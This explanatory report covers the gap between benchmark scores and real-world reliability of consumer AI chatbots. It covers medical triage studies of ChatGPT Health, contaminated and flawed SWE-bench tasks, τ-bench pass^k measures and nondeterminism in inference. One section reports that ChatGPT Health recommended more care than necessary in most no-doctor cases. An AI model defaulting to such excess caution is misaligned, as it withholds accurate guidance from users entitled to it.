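# Reliability of consumer-facing AI systems and the gap between benchmark scores and performance in use

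## What a benchmark score measures and what reliability means

Consumer-facing AI systems are programs such as ChatGPT and Gemini that answer questions from the public, and the chatbots that companies use to handle refunds, bookings and complaints. Each uses a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. Developers compare these models mainly through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers.

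Benchmark scores have risen quickly, but a high score does not always mean a system will perform well in ordinary use. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes a trial in which models that did well on standard tests performed worse when ordinary people consulted them.

Many people ask chatbots about health. OpenAI reported that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT health questions in June 2026 (*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, 2026), and more than 300 million by late July (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). In the United States, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons (*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and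 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults used them for health at least once a month, up from 17% two years before. Gallup and West Health (2026) put use at one in four adults, or over 66 million people, in the last months of 2025. These surveys used different questions, so among them only KFF's comparison with its own earlier figure shows growth.

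Fewer people ask AI about money. Writing for Gallup, Kemp reports in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* that three-quarters of Americans sought financial guidance in the past year, and 18% of those seekers used an AI tool. Only 3% of American adults have a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise.

RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most of them had told nobody. The Washington Times (2026) reported the researchers' estimate as roughly 8.2 million young people. People also use chatbots during crises far more serious than stress. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users express suicidal intent, which the technology newsletter Platformer calculated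 as 1.2 million of 800 million users. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

### How a benchmark score is made

Test makers begin by choosing the items. GPQA-Diamond consists of hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI's HealthBench uses realistic health conversations. τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates a customer-service desk, where the model must talk with a customer, look things up in a database and issue a refund or change a booking.

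An evaluator then writes the prompt, the text the model receives, made up of the question and any instructions for answering it. The evaluator also decides how many times to ask each question, which is typically once for tests like τ-bench.

Marking a model's answers is trivial for multiple choice, since a program can compare letters. Free text is much harder to mark because a correct answer can be worded in countless ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. So evaluators often have a second model do the marking, sometimes against a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench. Answer keys can also be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier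 audit had found errors in the other 24.

The last step is to average the marks. If a test has *n* items, and the mark *yᵢ* for item *i* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the score is (*y*₁ + … + *yₙ*) / *n*. A system that answers 90 of 100 items correctly scores 90%.

*New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two things that number can measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on these particular items, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the wider set of similar questions. People usually want to know the second, which is less certain. The usual estimate of its uncertainty is the standard deviation of the marks divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of items. For 90 right out of 100, that gives three percentage points, so the generalized accuracy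 could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 96%.

Even that range assumes that the hundred items resemble a random draw from the questions of interest. The items in a medical test are not a random sample of the questions worried parents type. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance released for comment in January 2026, acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. They appeal partly because they suit organisations short of time, expertise or money.

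### A parent asks about a fever

Suppose a father types into his phone at eleven at night that his daughter is really hot and won't drink, and asks what he can give her.

A test case about a child's fever includes her age, her temperature, how long she has been ill and what medicine she has had, because without those facts there may be no right answer to mark against. The father's question was not chosen for a test, and it leaves all of them out. Her age alone could change the advice. A fever in a baby under three months needs prompt medical attention, while the same temperature in a five-year-old who is drinking and playing usually does not.

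The model also receives more than his message, because he is using a deployed system, meaning the model plus the instructions, tools, filters and interface that a company has built around it. For example, the health feature that OpenAI launched in July 2026 draws on medical records and data from Apple's health app, with the user's permission. ChatGPT can also carry over memories from earlier chats. At launch, free users had a model called GPT-5.5 Instant, and paying users could have the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Two parents could therefore type the same words and have them go to different models with different background information attached. A benchmark score describes a model under the settings of the test, which don't exactly match what either parent is using.

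A father who asks an AI system about his sick daughter sees one of many replies it might have produced. He can then argue with it, add that she has a rash, or stop reading after the first line. No physician grades the reply against a rubric, so the only person judging it is the father, who asked because he didn't know the answer.

A father asking an AI system about his only child has one conversation, and an average success rate over thousands of other people's questions is little comfort if the system fails on his. A plain right-or-wrong test also counts a harmless slip and a missed emergency as one error each.

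Developers know much of this, and some of their tests now come closer to the father's situation. OpenAI had physicians write answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and the internet but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians compared those answers with the models'. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians. The model also missed warning signs less often and failed less often to ask for missing context. OpenAI also monitors live traffic, and reports that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but does not give the starting share. OpenAI is grading its own product, but this evidence is much closer to real use than an exam score. It still covers only the quality of the reply, not whether the father answers the follow-up question or what he does afterwards.

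### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do under favourable conditions, usually reported as its average success on a benchmark. Reliability, in the international standard definition that NIST has adopted, is the ability to perform as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". An engineer can list those conditions on a pump's data sheet, but for a public chatbot they are whatever people type.

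Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and process control handle reliability, and divided it into four parts that recur in all of these fields.

Consistency means getting the same result when the same task is repeated under the same conditions. If the father's wife asks the same question on her own phone with the same settings, she should not get the answer "go to hospital" when he got "wait until morning".

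Robustness means that a system keeps performing well when something changes that shouldn't matter. The system should handle "end my plan" as well as "cancel my subscription". It should also work when a database lists its columns in a new order, or when a lookup times out and has to be retried.

Predictability concerns whether anyone can anticipate a failure, and it has two components, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A system that gave every answer 80% confidence and was right 80% of the time would have perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check.

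The fourth part is limited severity, which means that when a system does fail, as every system sometimes will, the failure should be mild. The Princeton group calls this part safety and scores it with the classical formula for risk, the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. They leave it out of their overall reliability average because a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would look fine in an average. By comparison, the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

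### Two systems that both score 90%

Suppose an airline is choosing between two assistants, each tested on 100 kinds of request. The first handles 90 of them correctly every time and always fails the other ten, all of which involve bookings with an infant. The second can handle every kind of request but has a one-in-ten chance of getting it wrong on any given attempt. If each takes the test once, the first will score 90% and the second will probably score close to that.

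If the airline submits each request five times, the first assistant gets 90% of them right on all five attempts, while the second does so on only about 59% (0.9⁵). The airline can make the first assistant dependable by sending infant bookings to a human. The second assistant fails at random, so the airline can't tell which bookings to send. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses the same contrast to argue that failures that recur on the same requests allow targeted repair, while random failures do not.

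Random failure does have one advantage. If the second assistant's errors are independent, asking three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Asking the first assistant three times about an infant booking produces the same mistake each time. But majority voting only works if someone can compare the answers before acting on them, so it doesn't help a member of the public who asks once and acts.

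Real models fall between these extremes. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, and results varied mainly from question to question. On problems about whether a logical argument was valid, more of the variation was between repeated attempts at the same question.

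The Princeton group measures this by computing (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. A task gets 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Averaged over all tasks, the first airline assistant scores 1 and the second scores 0.64. Under this formula, a system with 90% average success cannot score below 0.64, and one with 99% cannot score below about 0.96. A system that almost never fails therefore has little room to be inconsistent, which qualifies Rabanser and colleagues' description of the parts of reliability as independent of capability. The models they tested still had plenty of room for inconsistency, and two years of releases had brought large gains in accuracy but only small ones in overall reliability.

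### When nobody checks the answer

How much reliability matters depends on whether a person checks the system's output. Programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants while the assistants were still quite unreliable, because programmers read the code before using it. An assistant that gets 90% of tasks right can be very useful with that check but may be unacceptable without it, since every failure then takes effect.

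The father with the feverish child can't act as a human check, because he has no training that would let him spot a plausible wrong answer. Often nobody else will look at it. In a poll from early 2026, KFF (2026) found that 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% for mental health advice. Some of the rest will have been correctly advised that they didn't need a doctor, so these figures don't measure harm. But about one user in five gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for turning to AI, and a similar share had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. These users may not have been able to get a second opinion.

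The last factor is how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone can undo it. An airline can pay a wrongly refused refund a week later, but no one can undo a night's delay in getting care for a seriously ill baby. Someone who misses a voter registration deadline on a chatbot's advice may be unable to vote in that election. A consumer-facing role is high-stakes when harms like these fall on a lay user whose answer no expert has checked.

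If the father does the wrong thing, there are several possible causes. The system may have given him a bad answer that it would not have given on a second attempt. He may not have mentioned that his daughter is ten weeks old, or he may have misread a good reply. Or the benchmark may have contained nothing like his question, so its score was not evidence about his case. Measurement errors can also exaggerate the problem, as when a faulty answer key marks correct work as wrong. The central question is how much of the gap between scores and use comes from the system, how much from the user and how much from the test, because each has a different remedy. The system would need a more consistent model, the user a better interface, and the test better questions or a better answer key.

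## How test questions and answer formats differ from real requests

Psychologists cannot measure a trait such as personality directly. They can only collect answers to questions that they hope reflect it, so they have long worried about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models and defines it as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the thing of interest.

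GSM8K, a popular maths benchmark, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It uses grade-school word problems and counts an answer as right if it exactly matches the key. A high score is good evidence that a model can solve such problems, weaker evidence that it reasons well about mathematics, and almost no evidence that it can work out whether a child needs a doctor.

Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Four in ten marked answers only by exact match, and 38% took material from human exams or other existing sources. Exams have quirks that suit their original purpose. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that work out neatly. A model's score on it would not predict how the model handles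 awkward numbers. Only 53% of the benchmarks came with any argument that they measured what they were supposed to. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies release themselves, such as HealthBench, so these percentages describe academic benchmarks and may be out of date.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the validity of benchmarks by comparing how they rank models. If two tests both measure reasoning, they should rank models in roughly the same order, and their rankings should agree less with those from a test of something else. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings on the 48 that gave usable results. In a regression on the benchmarks where they could compare answer formats, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).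 When they classified format only by whether a language model marked the answers, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared subject no longer predicted agreement.

One example from Desai and colleagues is BBQ, a widely used test for social bias. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Some of the correlation between tests of different skills probably reflects general ability, which raises a model's score on almost every test, and Desai and colleagues did not correct for this. They also excluded every benchmark with more than one turn, so their results don't cover back-and-forth conversations.

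### Cases that an expert has already written up

The person who writes a medical test question does part of the doctor's job by choosing the facts that matter and putting them in order. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) call what is missing from such questions the preformulation gap, which is the distance between a patient's vague or misleading first words and a problem that a clinician can work with.

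Hua and colleagues open with a message typed into ChatGPT in July 2026 by someone who is vomiting and wonders whether it is food poisoning. The reply listed possible causes, recommended sips of fluid and bland food, and gave a list of warning signs. It asked questions only at the end, including whether the user had any major medical conditions. Hua and colleagues imagine that this user takes insulin for diabetes and has skipped a dose. The vomiting could then be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A sick user who stopped reading at the advice about food would miss the question that would have revealed the diabetes.

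Doctors close the gap by taking a history, and diagnosis often depends on it. In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, Hampton and colleagues found that diagnoses based on the referral letter and history alone matched the final ones for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

Hua and colleagues tested whether models ask questions before giving advice. They wrote four cases, each beginning with a short message, with the danger emerging over the following ones. They ran each case on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, once as written and once with a short instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice. In 9 of the 12 runs without the instruction, mainly those that opened with a harmless-sounding message, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything. This happened in none of the runs with the instruction. When the message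 simply reported chest pain, all three models gave emergency warnings even without the instruction.

In a second, more informative set of runs, a language model played the patient and revealed medical facts only when asked. In one of three runs of the vomiting case without the instruction, and in none of three with it, the diabetes came up before the script forced the patient to reveal it. The instruction made the models ask questions earlier but did not lead them to the right ones.

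All three models had the medical knowledge, since they recognised the danger once the skipped insulin came up. They would therefore have scored well on a test that states the diabetes in its first line. They also corrected the patient's risky plans in 8 of 9 runs without the instruction. In the ninth, a patient with stomach pain planned to drink and go to sleep, and the model took "drink" to mean water. Four cases with one run each can't show how often this happens to real patients. There were also no doctors for comparison, and some early advice, such as taking small sips of fluid, is reasonable while waiting for an answer.

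Some tests make the system gather the facts itself by interviewing a simulated patient. Hua and colleagues point out that these consultations still begin from scenarios that researchers designed, so they do not isolate the effect of a patient opening with a vague or misleading complaint.

A simulated patient also answers from facts prepared in advance, whereas the father may not be able to find his thermometer or tell whether his daughter's breathing is unusually fast. Cases written to test diagnosis tend to involve an illness that needs diagnosing, but most children with a fever have a minor infection that passes. The father needs to know whether to go to hospital tonight, and a system can be excellent at naming rare diseases without being good at judging that.

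### Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

Even a realistic question gives a misleading score if the model has already seen the answer or if the answer key is wrong. The best-documented example of both is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks built from real problems that users reported in public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. Most leading developers quoted their scores on it until February 2026, when OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, stopped reporting its own scores and advised others to do the same.

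The first reason was contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. The reports and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used one model to question three others about the tasks, and all three could reproduce some of the details. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and original fix when given little more than the task's identification code.

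The second reason was problems with the tests used to grade answers. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

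That percentage covers only the hard tasks, but it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, partly by solving tasks that nobody should have been able to solve. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release history.

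Contamination raises scores and faulty answer keys lower them, so a plausible total can hide both errors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs *SWE-bench Verified* independently, previously estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. Its page on the benchmark now labels it "Flawed". Epoch AI also reports there that scores rose significantly after it upgraded the software through which the models work, a change unrelated to the models themselves.

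A fix can also pass every test and still be one that maintainers would reject. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, paid the maintainers of three of the projects to review AI-written fixes. They would have turned down many of the fixes that passed the tests.

These faults also occur outside programming. Models scored significantly lower on fresh questions similar to those in GSM8K than on the originals, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. The audit of τ-bench's airline tasks found faulty keys in customer-service tests too. Contamination is the more serious fault for the father because it makes a system look better than it is, while a faulty key makes it look worse. His own message has no published answer that a model could have memorized.

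### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

The marking rule can also distort a score. The clearest case is a dispute over whether a chatbot sends people to hospital when it should. Within days of OpenAI launching ChatGPT Health in January 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York had tested its triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patient needed. The figure was widely repeated. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, reported it to family doctors as 52% of "true emergencies".

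The researchers described 30 medical situations in short written cases, or vignettes. Each had one version with measurements, such as blood results and heart rate, and one without, for a total of 60. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency on a four-step scale: stay at home (A), see a doctor within weeks (B), see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C), or go to the emergency department now (D). For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

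The team then varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included an anchoring statement, such as a friend's view that the symptoms weren't serious. Each detail had two settings, so each of the 60 vignettes had 16 versions, which produced 960 answers in total.

Only four of the 60 vignettes had the emergency department as their single correct answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, with measurements included in one of each pair. The 52% figure comes from these four vignettes, for which 33 of ChatGPT Health's 64 answers were wrong. The asthma vignettes accounted for 28 of those errors. The other five came from the ketoacidosis vignette with blood results, while ChatGPT Health answered the version without them correctly all 16 times.

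A peer reviewer objected that the claim was too large for so few cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues responded by testing four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Including these answers lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Both figures depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is an estimate of how often the system misses emergencies in general. The reviewer also pointed out that the 16 versions mostly got the same answer, so the system had not really faced 960 separate tests.

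The system was too cautious with cases that needed no doctor. It recommended the right level of care for only 35% of them, and when these cases came without measurements, 95% of its answers recommended more care than necessary.

Every message in the study also set rules for the reply. ChatGPT Health had to use only the information given, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one letter from A to D and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question. According to Pulse Today, OpenAI responded that people do not typically use the product this way.

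The reviewer had raised the same point and suggested letting the system answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed format makes results reproducible, and confirmed that they had tried no other wording. They also argued that their error rate was probably a lower bound, because a system that misses half of emergencies when the information is clean and complete is unlikely to do better with the muddled messages that real people send. But this argument does not account for the system's ability to ask real patients questions, which the test did not allow.

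In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the answer format mattered. They first gave five models their own version of the asthma case, 25 times each with a required letter answer and 25 times each with a free-text reply. When required to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended emergency care every time. The other two models, both versions of Claude, were correct every time in both formats. In an early version of the paper, the researchers concluded that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures.

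A more careful replication by the same team did not support that conclusion. This time they tested six models on one version of each of the 60 published vignettes. They also had the cases rewritten as a patient might describe them, without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct level, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
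|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original template with letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The models now did slightly worse with free text than with the original template, and much worse on the emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the claim that natural conversation improves the models' performance, and changed "not model capability" in their title to "not only model capability".

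The free-text answers explain much of the 50%. For ketoacidosis without blood results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or could not be taken. The four-step scale has no level for this kind of conditional advice. Two language models scored the answers and often put such advice at level C, which means care within 24 to 48 hours. They had been told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. Every free-text answer they scored as under-triage on the emergency vignettes was placed at C, not at a less urgent level. A physician who looked at two of these answers agreed that they belonged at C and considered the advice safe.

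The same format effect can therefore make a model look dangerous in one experiment and cautious in the next. The replication can't establish that the models' advice stayed the same and only the scores changed, because each format produced a new answer. Having to choose a letter may itself make a model more likely to recommend the emergency department, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge.

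The answer format does not fully explain the Mount Sinai finding, however. In the asthma vignette with measurements, the patient had low oxygen, a breathing test result well below their usual level and slightly raised carbon dioxide, which together can mean that the lungs are starting to fail. ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency in 13 of 16 answers. The six models in the replication, given the same wording and also required to answer with a letter, chose the emergency department 12 times out of 12. Because the format was the same, the difference more likely comes from the model. The Mount Sinai log lists a version of GPT-5 mini, which is smaller than most of the models in the replication, and OpenAI has since moved its health feature to newer models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia.

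The asthma vignette without measurements is weaker evidence. ChatGPT Health rated its urgency too low in 15 of 16 answers, but the six other models mostly did the same in every format. The physician who audited the replication also doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, clearly needed an emergency department. The original three physicians, however, had followed published guidelines and agreed closely with one another. If doctors disagree about this case, 15 of the 33 failures partly reflect disagreement about the correct answer. On the other three vignettes, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate is 18 of 48, or 38%.

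Two other results depend little on the choice of letters. In borderline cases, an anchoring statement raised the share of answers that shifted to another level from 3.3% to 13.3%, and slightly more than half of the shifts were towards less urgent care. The answers with and without the statement used the same template, so the template can't account for the difference.

The other result concerns a banner that directs people at risk of suicide to a crisis line. When a user described thoughts of suicide and a method, the banner appeared in all 16 answers if the message contained only symptoms and in none of 16 if it also contained laboratory values and vital signs. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, described the alerts as inverted, appearing more reliably when the risk was lower. They look erratic rather than inverted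 in the full counts. Across seven scenarios, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) to users who had identified a method and in 25 of 128 answers (20%) to the rest. That is still a serious fault in a safety feature, and detecting it doesn't depend on how anyone marks an answer.

The evidence therefore does not support the claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies, or the claim that its failures were only a product of the test. Neither side tested the system by letting it ask questions and answering them, as the father would if he used it.

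### A benchmark made from real service tickets

*CirrusBench* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses real requests instead of invented questions. Its 1,925 tasks come from support tickets in which customers of a cloud-computing service asked for help with servers, websites, email and the like. About half of the tickets in the main set of 1,500 included a screenshot, which often showed the clock, the battery level and irrelevant menus.

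The best model, GPT-5, completed only 23.8% of the tasks that needed no tools and 16.7% of those that did. It completed 46% of tasks with a single key step and 5% of those with five or more. The models did worst where the human agent had asked the customer for more information. They tended to propose a solution straight away, much as the models in the vomiting case recommended bland food.

Yu and colleagues changed the tickets in ways that mostly make the tasks easier, so the 23.8% figure for GPT-5 does not measure the share of customers the model could help. They kept only tickets that had ended in a solution, removed greetings, joined messages that customers had sent in fragments and converted the screenshots to text. They also attached up to five relevant documents to each task, so the model did not have to search for them.

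The marking, by contrast, can make the scores too low. A second language model checked whether each reply contained the key information from the human agent's reply, so a different solution that would also have worked could count as a failure. This marker agreed with human experts on 91% of a sample of 141 judgements, and it can make a mistake at each step of a longer task. The newest model in the test, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025, so the scores are also weak evidence about the systems that companies can buy now.

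Old tickets have another limitation, which better marking would not remove. The customer's next message was a reply to the human agent, so if the model asks a sensible question that the agent never asked, the ticket contains no answer and the test may have to stop there.

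## Repeating and rewording the same request

Evaluators often ask a model each question only once, but asking again often produces a different answer. Rewording the question can also change the answer.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software then typically draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

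The probability of token *i* is exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*zⱼ*/*T*) over all tokens *j*, where *zᵢ* is the token's score and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how likely lower-scoring tokens are to be chosen. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service system choosing how to start on a refund request. The system has only four possible next tokens, each of which triggers an action.

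| Next action | Score | Probability at *T* = 0.5 | At *T* = 1 | At *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, this system would look up the order in about two out of three conversations and turn the customer down in about one out of fifty. The model also computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated, so one unlikely token near the start can change everything that follows.

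Even at a temperature of zero, identical requests to shared servers often get different answers because of rounding. At that setting, most software takes the highest-scoring token every time instead of drawing at random, so the answers should match, and many evaluators assume that they do.

Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in a common 16-bit format, which has no number between 1 and about 1.008. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.008. Adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives 1, because each step rounds back down. Differences of this size rarely matter, but they can change which of two tokens scores higher when their scores are almost the same.

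The order of the additions changes because a server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't see or control. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines described this in September 2025 on the company's research blog, *Connectionism*. They found that most of the individual calculations repeat exactly if the batch stays the same, which counts against a common explanation that parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order.

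According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the team ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different completions. After they rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. In one test the change raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42, a large increase for a company with millions of users. The problem persisted in November 2026, when *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) described the same prompt giving different text when run alone and in a batch.

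The effect of hardware and batch size on accuracy depends on the test. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with random sampling off, on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On the 2024 AIME, which had only 30 questions, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or about three questions. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point. Average accuracy can stay that steady while the answers to individual questions change between right and wrong, and someone asking a single question would notice only that change.

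### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* succeed. For a single attempt, both equal the ordinary success rate. As *k* grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

A programmer may care most about pass@k, because she can generate ten versions of a program, test them and keep one that works. An airline's system gets only one attempt at each customer's rebooking, so the airline needs it to get the same kind of request right every time, which is what pass^k measures.

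To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. The usual estimate for a task is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. This share is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The evaluator then averages these estimates over the tasks.

Suppose an agent (a system that can use tools and take actions) passes three of four runs at a task. Both runs succeed in three of the six possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%. The matching formula for pass@k is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). With *k* = 2, it gives 100%, because only one run failed and every pair therefore contains at least one success.

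Running each task once and raising the overall success rate to the power *k* saves money, but it gives the same estimate for both kinds of airline assistant described earlier. If each has an 80% success rate, the estimated chance of passing five attempts in a row is 33% (0.8⁵). That is correct for an assistant with an 80% chance on every task, but one that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest passes all five attempts on 80% of tasks.

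If attempts at the same task are independent, pass^k (the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, averaged across tasks) is at least the average success rate raised to the power *k* and at most the average itself. An 80% score is therefore compatible with any pass^5 between 33% and 80%, and only repeated runs can narrow that range.

*DuplexWorld* (2026), a test of voice agents that talk to customers, shows how inaccurate the shortcut of cubing the single-attempt rate can be. In its business tasks, the measured pass^3 was between 1.2 and 91 times that cube. A factor of 91 is possible only for an agent that succeeds less than about 11% of the time, so the absolute difference is small. The voice agents were unreliable even when pass^k was measured directly. The best of them had a pass^5 of about 15%, while the top three reached 72–77% when one success in several tries was enough.

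### τ-bench and its successors

pass^k comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*. They worked at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, and they wrote 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent gets a rulebook and tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the database ends up in the one correct state and its messages contain both figures. A program can check this instantly, so no one has to judge the conversation. The check misses some faults. For example, an agent can pass even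 if it breaks the rules by processing the return without first asking the customer to confirm.

The best model at the time, GPT-4o, passed about 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of passing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been 2%. Its successes were therefore concentrated in tasks that it solved nearly every time.

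Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to zero and the simulated customer's to one, so most of the deliberate randomness was in what the customer wrote. Repeated runs of a task were therefore different conversations about the same problem. A fall in pass^k on τ-bench reflects the agent's sensitivity to the customer's wording as well as any inconsistency in its responses to identical messages. This is arguably more useful to an airline than a measure of the inconsistency alone, since no two customers will type the same messages.

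Newer models do far better on tasks of this kind. *GRADUS* (2026) reports results on τ²-bench, an updated version of τ-bench that adds technical support for mobile phones. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average success rate of 90% and a pass^3 of 82%, and GPT-5.2 had 86% and 76%.

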